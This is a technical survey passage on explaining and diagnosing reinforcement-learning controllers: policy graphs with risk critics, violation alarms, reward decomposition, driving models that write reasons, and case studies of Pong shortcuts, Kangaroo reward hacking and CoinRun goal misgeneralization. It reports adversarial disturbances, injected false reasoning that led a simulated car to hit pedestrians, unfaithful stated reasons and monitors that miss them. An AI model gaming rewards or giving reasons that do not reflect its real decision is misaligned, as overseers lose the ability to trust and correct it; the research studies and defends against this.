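$$\text{value error} + \text{average disagreement about the action} + \alpha\,|C|$$

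The first penalty is high if the graph's transitions give a poor estimate of the states' values. The second is high if states in the same cluster lead to different actions. The third grows with the number of clusters $|C|$, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the program penalises large graphs.

The transition probabilities in step 4 are simple shares:

$$P(c \to c') = \frac{\text{recorded steps from } c \text{ to } c'}{\text{recorded steps that start in } c}$$

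Suppose engineers record 80 runs of the cart, one of them with the pallet 4 metres in front of the stripe. An ordinary run has two steps at full speed and four steps of braking. The accident run has two of each. If the graph has one node for approaching, one for braking and separate nodes for the two endings, the result is:

| From | To | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | Approaching | 80 of 160 | 0.5 |
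| Approaching | Braking | 80 of 160 | 0.5 |
| Braking | Braking | 238 of 318 | 0.748 |
| Braking | At rest | 79 of 318 | 0.248 |
| Braking | Collision | 1 of 318 | 0.003 |

The graph is small and easy to read, but misleading in two ways. It makes the cart seem to decide at random each second whether to brake, while the real cart always brakes after exactly two seconds. The arrow to the collision also starts at "braking", although the last avoidable mistake happened during the approach. Giving the collision its own node is a design choice. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) used a single final node for both winning and losing in its graph for blackjack.

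To label the clusters, the user writes short descriptions such as "the car is moving fast", and the program tests each one on every state in a cluster. A description goes into the label if it is true for more than a set share of the states. The program joins descriptions with "and" if they usually occur together, and otherwise with "or". An earlier method by Hayes and Shah required a description to be true of every state in the group, so it often produced no label. The more tolerant rule nearly always gives a label, but the label can be false for a minority of the states.

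McCalmon and colleagues use the Mountain Car task, in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley, to show what a good graph can reveal. In their graph, the car first alternates between its actions at the bottom to build momentum, instead of accelerating toward the goal on the right as a newcomer might expect. It stops accelerating high on the left slope, then rolls down and up the other side to the goal. CAPS marks the node on the left slope as *critical*, its term for the 10% of nodes where the policy most strongly favours one action. Saulières found eight works on critical states, with varying definitions, so the word does not always imply danger.

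Liu and colleagues later labelled each node with the expected time to the goal and the probability of failure. A neural network trained on about 100,000 recorded states estimates the failure probability for each state, and the node shows the average over its states. Users can also ask what would happen if the controller took a different action in a critical state. The program then forces that action and lets the controller continue.

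### xSRL: adding risk to the graph

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, extended CAPS for safety work. They train two separate networks, called critics, on recorded behaviour. One estimates the future task reward and the other the future cost of safety violations:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Because an episode ends at the first violation, $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is the probability that the controller will cause a violation, provided that a violation counts as 1 and there is no discounting. Unlike the risk behind a model-based shield, $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is the risk if the controller continues with its own policy. The critics need neither a model of the environment nor access to the controller's internals, but they only estimate this risk.

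The program then attaches averages to the graph. For an abstract state $B$ that contains $n$ recorded states, the risk of action $a$ is

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(B,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in B} Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$$

and it calculates the expected task reward in the same way. A developer can now see for each region how much the controller expects to gain and how dangerous its actions are.

To look for weaknesses in a controller, Shefin and colleagues record 500 episodes, build a graph from them and list the states in which the estimated risk of the controller's action exceeds a limit. They then run another 500 episodes, replacing the controller's action with a harmful one in a chosen share of the risky states. The harmful actions come from a second policy trained to cause violations. They graph these disturbed episodes too, so that developers can compare the risks in the two graphs and see where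 the controller fails to recover.

The researchers tested this on simulated agents that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They measured safety as how long an agent acted safely, as a share of the maximum episode length. Harmful actions at a rate of 50% reduced safety by about 72%.

This result shows how harmful wrong actions are in those states, but not that the agent would choose them by itself. If engineers forced the cart to keep its speed 8 metres from the stripe on an ordinary day, it would hit the pallet, but the cart always brakes there when it chooses its own actions.

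The risk critic can also operate a shield that repairs unsafe behaviour without retraining the original network. Whenever the estimated risk of the chosen action exceeds a threshold, a separate safety policy chooses a safer one. Shefin and colleagues tried safety policies from two earlier methods, AdvExRL and RRL-MF, and compared them with SQRL, which trains an agent for its task and for safety together. The agent with the AdvExRL safety policy, which learns to behave as differently as possible from an adversary that seeks safety violations, was the safest under attack.

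The shield blocks the dangerous action, but the original network would still choose it. The shield also fails wherever the critic underestimates the risk. Because it uses the critic's estimate for each state, its success is not evidence that the averaged graph is accurate.

### What a diagnosis can rest on

Shefin and colleagues measured the accuracy of their graphs separately. They ran each agent for about 2,000 time steps, compared its behaviour with the graph's predictions, and averaged the results over five graphs:

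| Agent | Actions predicted correctly | Correct policy identified | Error in risk | Error in task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, undisturbed | 63.4% | – | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Original, under attack | 42.8% | – | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| With AdvExRL safety policy | 34.3% | 59.2% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| With RRL-MF safety policy | 31.7% | 94.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| Trained with SQRL | 32.4% | – | 62.8% | 25.6% |

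The third column shows how often the graph correctly identified whether the task policy or the safety policy had chosen the action. The task policy took most of the actions for the agent with the 94.7% score, so always answering "task policy" would also score well for that agent. The paper's introduction gives the error in risk as below 33.5%, but only the AdvExRL agent's error is that low.

Even for the undisturbed agent, the graph is wrong about more than a third of single actions. If these errors are independent, it predicts five actions in a row correctly with a probability of only

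$$0.634^5 \approx 0.10$$

For the repaired agents, the corresponding figure is below 0.5%. An investigator therefore can't use such a graph to reconstruct how an accident happened. Because the graph often predicts a different action from the one the agent took, it also can't support a claim about why the agent turned left at a certain point.

The risk figures are also rough. If the errors are shares of the range between the lowest and highest risk, the SQRL agent's graph, with an error of 62.8%, would do worse than always guessing the middle of the range, which would never be off by more than 50%. A small difference in risk between the disturbed and undisturbed graphs may therefore be meaningless. The errors also measure only how far the graph's averages are from the critic's estimates for individual states, so if the critic is wrong about collisions, even a graph with no error would repeat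 the mistake.

The graph can still show an engineer where to look. If the risk in one region rises sharply under attack, the engineer can take individual states from that region, check the critic's estimate for each, and re-run the original controller from them, basing the conclusion on the re-runs. Shefin and colleagues also tested the graphs on people, but a reader who understands a graph perfectly will still be misled by its errors.

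### Predicting violations during operation

Abstract states can also supply an alarm. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, group states by the controller's Q-values instead of by what the states look like. They divide each action's Q-value by a fixed number $d$ and round the result up to a whole number:

$$k(s,a) = \left\lceil Q(s,a)/d \right\rceil$$

States that get the same whole numbers for all actions form one abstract state, so a larger $d$ makes the grouping coarser. At 16 metres from the stripe, the cart's Q-values are 4 for keeping speed and −4 for braking. At 12 metres they are 5 and −4. These two states merge when $d = 10$ but not when $d = 1$. The state at 8 metres, where keeping speed has a Q-value of −103 and braking has 6, stays separate from the other two for both values of $d$.

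SMARLA turns each episode into a list of ones and zeros that records which abstract states the controller has visited so far. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learns from safe and unsafe episodes to estimate the probability of a safety violation. The system updates this probability at every step and calculates a confidence interval from the spread of the trees' predictions. It raises an alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%.

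The researchers tested it on 1,000 new episodes of each of three tasks. A violation meant leaving the permitted part of the track in the pole-balancing task, crossing the left border in Mountain Car, and colliding in the highway task.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average step of the alarm | Average steps left before the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 11 | 41 | 104 |
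| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 21 | 74 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 4 | 3 |

In the two simple tasks, SMARLA predicted every violation early enough for a safety system to act. On the highway it missed 19 collisions and produced about as many false alarms as correct predictions. Some warnings came just one step before the crash. Counting how often the car visited each abstract state, instead of only recording whether it did, made predictions more accurate late in an episode but increased false alarms to 67.

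The choice of $d$ strongly affects the results. If the grouping is too coarse, dangerous and harmless states merge and accuracy falls. If it is too fine, the random forest has trouble learning from so many abstract states. The best settings reduced 424,962 recorded states to 1,659 abstract states in the pole task, and 115,730 to 136 on the highway. Suitable values of $d$ depend on the scale of the rewards. Accuracy was highest between 0.1 and 0.3 for the pole, but anywhere from 0.5 to 1,000 for Mountain Car. Some settings that were equally accurate on complete episodes took more steps than others to reach their best accuracy during a run, so Zolfagharian and colleagues recommend testing for early warning separately.

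SMARLA depends on the controller's estimates changing before an accident. The cart's estimates never change beforehand, so it visits the same abstract states as on any other day, whatever the choice of $d$, and SMARLA raises no alarm. Another weakness is that SMARLA ignores abstract states that were absent from its training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues mention stopping the machine in such states as the more cautious option. They found few of these states in their tests, but a robot in a changed environment may encounter many.

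Because the alarm gives no reason for a warning, the researchers interpreted warnings by comparing the probability curve with a recording of the episode. In one highway episode, the probability began to rise at step 12, as the car approached a slower vehicle at high speed, and passed 50% at step 14. The comparison shows the circumstances of the coming crash, but not why the car failed to slow down.

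### What the controller expects

A Q-value adds up everything the controller expects to gain or lose, so very different expectations can produce the same number. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed *reward decomposition* in 2019. If the reward is a sum of separate parts, the network can learn a Q-value for each part:

$$Q(s,a) = Q_1(s,a) + Q_2(s,a) + \cdots + Q_K(s,a)$$

The cart's reward has parts for time, for stopping at the stripe and for collisions. One second before its collision became unavoidable, the decomposition would be:

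| Action | Time | Stopping at the stripe | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed, network's estimate | −5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Keep speed, true value | −3 | 0 | −100 | −103 |
| Brake, network's estimate | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The 0 in the first row means that the network predicted no collision. An entry of −5 would have meant that it predicted a 5% chance of a crash, but that the reward for reaching the stripe outweighed the expected penalty. Engineers would then need to change the rewards, whereas for the real cart they need better training data.

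Reward decomposition requires a reward function that engineers can split into parts. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to do the splitting, by rewriting the reward function's code and naming each component. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines the decomposed values with HIGHLIGHTS clips, so that viewers see what the agent does in important states and the reward it is predicted to gain from each component.

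Rewards can also be split by time. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52, which look much alike. The forecasts for the next five steps are easier to tell apart:

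| Direction | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The total rewards before discounting are equal, so the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner. To produce such forecasts, Towers and colleagues give the network one output for each of the next $N$ rewards and another for all later rewards. For long episodes, one output can cover several steps. They retrained existing Atari agents this way with little loss of performance. The forecasts then explain the retrained agent, which may not share every fault of the original.

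Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, leave the policy unchanged and train a separate predictor. It can forecast any quantity $o$ that users choose, $h$ steps after an action:

$$O_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1}) \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,\right]$$

If $o$ is 1 when a collision happens and 0 otherwise, the result is the probability of a collision at that step. An accurate forecast for the cart at second 1 would be 0, 0, 1 for keeping speed and 0, 0, 0 for braking, which shows both the danger and the time left. The predictor learns without a model of the environment. Its forecast for $h$ steps ahead should match its forecast for $h-1$ steps ahead from the next state, and training reduces the difference.

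The outputs that Towers and colleagues add to the agent's value network give the agent's own forecast, while a separate predictor estimates what will actually happen if the agent continues. A large gap between the two, such as 0 and 1 for the cart's collision, shows where the agent's forecast is wrong. This only works if the predictor's training data included misplaced pallets.

### Rare states and averages

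*StructRL* (2026) builds graphs from recorded transitions for planning, and distinguishes two faults that also affect graphs made for explanation. Grouping can merge states that lead to different places, and the record may lack a transition that matters. The paper cautions that a transition missing from the record may still be possible.

How often this happens depends on the size of the record. If a fraction $p$ of episodes contains a certain hazard, the chance that $n$ independent episodes all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. With the amounts of data that these methods used, the chances are:

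| Record | Episodes | Hazard in 1 of 100 episodes | Hazard in 1 of 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | 50 | 61% | 95% |
| CAPS, for the cart | 80 | 45% | 92% |
| xSRL, before the disturbance | 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| SMARLA, for Mountain Car | 2,200 | practically 0 | 11% |

Deliberately disturbing an agent helps reveal only some hazards. The attack in xSRL changes the agent's actions, so it can push an agent toward a wall it would normally avoid. But changing the cart's actions cannot put a pallet in front of the stripe, so engineers would also have to change the scene.

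Averaging can hide a hazard even when the record contains it. In the 80 recorded runs of the cart, the "approaching" node has 160 states. Two come from the accident run, and since the cart never reacts to the pallet, a collision is already certain in both. In the other 158 the risk is 0. A perfect critic would therefore give the node an average risk of

$$\frac{158 \times 0 + 2 \times 1}{160} = 0.0125$$

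For the "braking" node, the average is 2/318, or about 0.006. An engineer who checks every node with a risk above 0.1 would check neither node.

A node for the four states with a misplaced pallet would show a risk of 1, but CAPS is unlikely to create it, because the cart takes the same actions in these states as on an ordinary day, its network gives them the same values, and every extra node adds to the size penalty. The English label for the "approaching" node would also leave out the pallet, because "pallet in front of the stripe" is true for only 1.25% of the node's states.

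Showing each node's highest risk next to its average would expose the accident. But with an imperfect critic, the highest of 160 estimates may just be the one with the largest error, so engineers would have to re-run the state that produced it before trusting it.

In very small environments, researchers can avoid gaps in the record by building the graph from the policy's action in every state. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) studied agents that had to reach different goals on a grid, where a good overall success rate can hide goals that the agent rarely reaches. A score based on the policy's single moves near each goal found 93% of the goals with low success rates, and 92% of the goals it flagged had low success rates. Some goals failed even though the nearby moves were right, because the agent got stuck elsewhere on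 the way. Finding those required the whole graph, which is not feasible to build for a robot whose states are camera images.

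## Explanations written in words

A CAPS graph labels each group of states with short phrases such as "the car is moving fast". A full sentence can also give a reason, for example "There is a pallet ahead, so brake." How far an investigator can trust that reason depends on where the sentence came from. Some controllers write out their reasoning before they act, and only this kind of text can influence their actions. In other systems, a separate language model describes the controller's behaviour from a record of it. A language model can also reword the output of another explanation method, such as a list of Shapley values, for people who can't interpret the numbers.

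### How controllers learn to write reasons

Zawalski and colleagues introduced embodied chain-of-thought, in which a robot reasons in text. They trained a robot policy to write out intermediate steps before acting, and argued that people could then inspect and correct the plan. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting the text once per run, based on human feedback, raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

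Such a model works in two stages:

$$c \sim \pi(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim \pi(a \mid x, c)$$

The model first generates the text $c$ from the input $x$, which includes the camera images and any instruction. It then generates the action $a$ from both $x$ and $c$. Because the images are still available in the second stage, the action need not depend on the text.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a driving model to write reasons:

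1. Select moments in recorded drives when the driver made a clear decision. For a reaction such as braking, the chosen moment is usually half a second before the car's behaviour changes.
2. Have a person or the language model GPT-5 list what was visible in the previous two seconds that could have influenced the decision. The annotator then looks at the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and writes a short reason.
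3. Train the network to reproduce both the reason and the driver's trajectory.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards good reasons, trajectories that match the stated decision, and safe, smooth driving.

The reasons in the training data are an outside annotator's interpretation. If a car slows near a pedestrian, the annotator will probably write that it slowed for the pedestrian, but the driver may have reacted to something else.

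NVIDIA tested the rewards on a small version of the model. A language model graded the reasoning, and simple rules checked whether the trajectory matched it:

| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Match between text and trajectory | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With rewards for reasoning and matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
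| With rewards for reasoning, matching and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good reasons made the text more convincing but less accurate about what the car would do. The reward for matching the text and the action corrected this, but a network can get that reward either by acting on the text or by deriving the text and the action separately from the same images. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) used 200 driving samples to compare Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

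Developers are still extending the approach. TMTPost (2026) reports that NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super for commercial use in August 2026, with outputs that include written reasoning to help developers check its decisions. In December, NVIDIA (2026) described using Alpamayo for robot navigation. Speed is a constraint that NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) addresses. Writing about 40 tokens took 70 of the 99 milliseconds that Alpamayo-R1 needed for each decision. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cautions that a faster model may keep the driving improvements from training on reasons but lose the link between its reasoning and its actions.

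### A plausible sentence and the real cause

Suppose engineers train three versions of the warehouse cart to write a sentence before each action. On an ordinary day, 8 metres from the stripe, all three write "There is a pallet ahead, so brake", and all three brake. They work differently, however:

- **Cart A** writes the sentence because it detects the pallet, and brakes because of the sentence.
- **Cart B** also writes the sentence because it detects the pallet, but brakes because of the stripe.
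- **Cart C** writes the sentence whenever it detects the stripe, and brakes because of the sentence.

The stated reason is true only for Cart A. Engineers can test this by changing the sentence or the camera image:

| Test | Cart A | Cart B | Cart C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | brakes | brakes | brakes |
| Replace the sentence with "The aisle is clear, so keep speed" | keeps speed | brakes | keeps speed |
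| Erase the pallet from the image | keeps speed | brakes | brakes |
| Erase the stripe from the image | brakes | keeps speed | keeps speed |

Checking whether the sentence matches the action doesn't distinguish the carts. Replacing the sentence shows that Cart B's action doesn't depend on it, but Cart C passes this test even though its stated reason is also false. Erasing the pallet shows that both carts' stated reasons are false, and erasing the stripe identifies the real cause. Engineers need both the replacement and erasure tests because correcting the sentence would change Cart C's action but not Cart B's.

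### Replacing the reasoning of driving models

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reasoning of three driving models in the CARLA simulator. As a control, it reinserted each model's original reasoning, which changed nothing.

The speed change that the model ORION stated in its text was compatible with the actual one in 74–100% of cases, depending on the situation and distance. But the meaning of the text had little to do with this agreement. Inserting a text that ORION had written before braking shortened its planned path in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same text with its words shuffled had almost the same effect, and a text that only repeated the word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 metres.

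Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, often produced text that disagreed with its actions near obstacles, partly because it kept producing instructions to brake after the car had almost stopped. But when researchers inserted reasons into the text, the car's driving changed as those reasons would suggest. On an empty road, text about a car ahead shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by 0.39 metres, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers kept inserting the text about a car ahead, the vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would normally have been after 5.9 seconds.

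Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models on recorded scenes. Any change of wording may shift a trajectory slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}},\, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrased}},\, a_{\text{own}})$$

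Here $a_{\text{own}}$ is the trajectory that follows the model's own text, and $D$ is the average distance between two trajectories. For comparison, they measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. The last column of the table shows how often the unedited trajectory ended on the side the text named.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Stated side correct |
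|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

Removing their text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing the decision in it. AutoVLA's text still predicted the side correctly in 89% of cases, so text can predict an action well without causing it.

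Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and action as weak, while Nguyen and colleagues call the text of Alpamayo 1.5 "strongly causal". Their measurements conflict less than these descriptions do. Rewriting one sentence has a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, which is a lot because blanking them removes most of what the model needs to drive. Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures for Alpamayo as upper limits because CARLA's images differ from the real ones in Alpamayo's training data.

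The measurement method may partly explain the poor results for left and right. *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge as a temporary shift to one side, but Manalu and colleagues checked only where the trajectory ended. A car that moves right around a truck and then returns to its lane could fail this test. Even so, a reader could infer almost nothing from "nudge left" about where the car would be a few seconds later.

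The researchers also erased from the image the object that each model had given as its reason. Three models then wrote new reasons that did not treat the erased object as present. But the new trajectory did not always match the new reason. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same.

Training may strengthen the link between a model's explanations and its actions. Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model by rewarding it when its scene description, justification, decision and trajectory were consistent with one another. On edited images of rare situations, it responded to the changes 1.6 times as well as a leading model.

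### When correcting the text helps

If text influences a controller, correcting the text may prevent an accident, but a false statement may cause one. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly inserted statements that the road was clear and that Alpamayo 1.5 should accelerate. The model had always stopped for pedestrians without this text, but with it, the model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane, so clear visual evidence could override the text. The models also produce false statements on their own. With a pedestrian in the lane, the two Alpamayo models generated text about things that weren't there in 17–21% of cases, and ORION did so in 50–72%.

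Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, built a monitor called TRUST to correct such errors before the controller acts. TRUST is a second network that uses the images and the words so far to predict whether the finished reasoning will be correct. If that seems unlikely, it shifts the choice of the next word toward better continuations. With TRUST, the share of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning that a language model judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%.

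On 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%, or 14 fewer collisions. On all 888 drives, it fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, or 8 fewer collisions, a drop that could be due to chance. The other drives therefore had about 6 more collisions.

The same method, TRUST, did not raise task success for a robot arm controlled by DeepThinkVLA, which writes new reasoning before every ten motor commands. Statements about whether the robot was holding something became more accurate, rising from 69% to 90%, but task success stayed at about 78%. Without TRUST, when the reasoning stated an intention to grasp or release, the gripper moved as stated 9% of the time, moved the opposite way 15% of the time and barely moved the rest of the time. In a separate test of 100 episodes, the robot succeeded in 86 with its own reasoning, 89 with correct reasoning, 90 with gibberish and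 91 with no reasoning. These differences are too small to rank the conditions.

Trinh and colleagues found a much stronger influence in the same model. They used ten tasks that share one scene, so the camera image doesn't reveal which task the robot should do. They then swapped the names of objects, turning "turn on the stove" into "turn on the cream cheese box":

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success compared with no swap |
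|---|---|---|
| Correct | Names swapped | −20.8 points |
| Names swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | −85.8 points |
| Names swapped | Written from the correct instruction | −38.0 points |

Correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points when the instruction was wrong. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the robot could still get its goal from the instruction, which probably explains much of the difference. How much a written reason affects the robot's behaviour therefore depends on the situation as well as the model, so investigators need to test it in the scene where the failure happened.

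*DeepThinkVLA* (2025) notes that imitation training alone can't guarantee that text influences a robot's actions, because words and motor commands are different kinds of output. The link may be easier to learn when the action is also text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with most of the reasoning from another, and the agent's preferred action followed the transplanted reasoning in 68.9% of cases.

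### Descriptions by a separate language model

A language model outside the controller has to infer the controller's reasons from the information it is given. A log of ordinary runs supports "the cart brakes for pallets" and "the cart brakes for the stripe" equally well. Given that the cart should avoid collisions, the model will probably choose the pallet, because that would be the sensible reason to brake. In a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, language models had difficulty inferring an agent's decision-making from its recorded behaviour alone.

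Researchers can give the language model better evidence. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, calculated how much each input contributed to an agent's action. They then gave these contributions to a language model, together with the state, the action and the agent's goal. Human experts scored the resulting explanations from 0 to 2 for *soundness*, meaning correct logic and physics, and for *fidelity*, meaning that the text names the inputs with the largest contributions. In a spacecraft-landing task, the average soundness scores were:

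| Language model | Single prompt | With repeated self-criticism | After training on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Typical errors included firing the left engine "to counter right tilt", which is the wrong way round. All these models date from 2024, and the best made no errors on this simple task, so such errors may matter less with current models. Language models can also do some of the checking. A panel of three matched the experts' soundness scores for 76% of explanations and their fidelity scores for 72%.

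The soundness score assumes that the agent acts sensibly, which is a more lasting problem for diagnosis. An explanation gets full marks only if it shows how the action serves the agent's goal, so "the agent pushes left to move away from the pad" scores 0. If a faulty agent does push left for that reason, the accurate explanation gets the lowest score. The fidelity score has a different weakness, because it compares the text with the calculated contributions and not with the controller. The conditional Shapley values for the original cart wrongly gave the pallet as much credit as the stripe, and an explanation that repeated this mistake would get full marks for fidelity.

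Another check is to allow only concepts that appear in the controller's own program. This is possible for readable programs like the one in Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, which assigns factory jobs to machines. It gives priority to the job with the most work remaining if

$$1.00 + 0.79\,L - 0.84\,M + 1.20\,O - 0.84\,J - 1.84\,T > 0$$

where $M$ is the share of machines available, $O$ is the share of operations available, and $L$, $J$ and $T$ measure how evenly work and time are distributed. The paper does not add a language model, but the program shows what the check could catch. It would reject "because a customer complained", since the program has no such input. It would accept "because many machines were free", although $M$ has a negative weight and counts against this choice. Catching that error requires recalculating the condition with a different value of $M$.

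Similarly, an explanation restricted to what a record contains can still misdiagnose a failure. MIND's failure notes mostly agreed with the record about the grasp and movement, but usually named the wrong type of failure.

### Using a reason that nobody has tested

An untested written explanation can save time by suggesting what to test first. If a car's behaviour is attributed to a stopped van, engineers can erase the van and re-run the scene before trying 18 other objects. If there was no van, there is an error, but it may be in the text rather than in what the controller used to steer.

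A contradiction between text and action is also useful because engineers can detect it while the machine is running. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to monitor driving models for such contradictions. The comparison is difficult because the text refers to things in the scene, such as a lane or another car, while the trajectory is a list of coordinates. Foutter and colleagues prove that, assuming a perfect consistency check, text that determines the action must be consistent with it. A contradiction is therefore evidence against the stated reason, but agreement doesn't confirm it because text can match an action without having determined it.

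Such a monitor could miss some failures, as the misplaced pallet shows. At second 1, the pallet is 8 metres away and the stripe is 12. Cart B writes "There is a pallet ahead, so brake" but keeps its speed. A monitor could detect the contradiction and apply the brakes in time. Cart C doesn't detect the stripe within braking distance, so it writes "The aisle is clear, so keep speed" and keeps its speed. Its text and action agree until it hits the pallet, so the monitor has no contradiction to detect.

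## Case reports from research agents and road vehicles

The warehouse cart is an invented example, so its fault was known from the start. Investigators of real controllers start with a bad outcome, or only a suspicion, and have to work back to the cause. They can re-run a simulated agent as often as they like, but after a road accident they usually have only one recording.

### Pong agents that followed the wrong paddle

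In the Atari game Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that their agents relied on the opponent's paddle rather than the ball. Neural networks have played Pong well for more than a decade, and had appeared to do so by following the ball.

They noticed this because they had built an agent whose decision process people can read. Its first stage lists the objects on the screen and their positions, and its second calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A decision tree, which the researchers used VIPER to extract from a small network, then chooses the action. In the situation they examined, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's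 program makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the opponent's height and the ball's was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

The tree belonged to one readable agent, and ordinary networks might have played differently. To find out, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. Because the unfamiliar sight of a screen without an opponent might confuse a network, a second test left the opponent visible but made it stand still after returning the ball. Delfosse and colleagues conclude from the two tests that importance maps, a kind of saliency map, can be seriously misleading. The maps had marked the player, the ball and the opponent as relevant, which looked like sensible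 play. The opponent did matter, but the maps did not show that the agent could not play without it.

Ordinary scores would not have revealed the fault, because the shortcut barely lowers the score in the standard game. An earlier agent trained with the same algorithm averaged 20.7 points out of 21, compared with 14.6 for human players. To fix the fault, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, which could then play both the standard game and the version with the invisible opponent.

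The same study also describes a fault in the reward itself. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents therefore tend to stay there, scoring fairly high without completing any levels. Removing a misleading input would not fix this. When the researchers added a reward for moving toward the joey, the agent completed the level.

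Changing the reward can also create a new fault. In a skiing game, researchers first added a reward based on the distances to the two flags of the next gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so they had to add another reward for speed.

### CoinRun agents that ran past the coin

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

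The researchers found this fault without needing an explanation method, by changing the one feature that had never varied in training. To confirm that the agents had not simply become less capable, they counted runs in which an agent died or got stuck separately from runs in which it reached the end without the coin.

The overall success rate is much harder to interpret. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. The paper's baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, since a character that runs to the right touches many coins on the way. The difference of 3.63 points may only mean that the standard agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends, not that it had partly learned to seek coins.

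That agent had trained on 100,000 different levels, so a shortage of data was not the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the original experiment and showed that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough to produce agents that found coins anywhere. *CoinRun* tried another remedy, in which the agent kept learning on levels with moved coins but received no rewards there. This agent turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end of the level.

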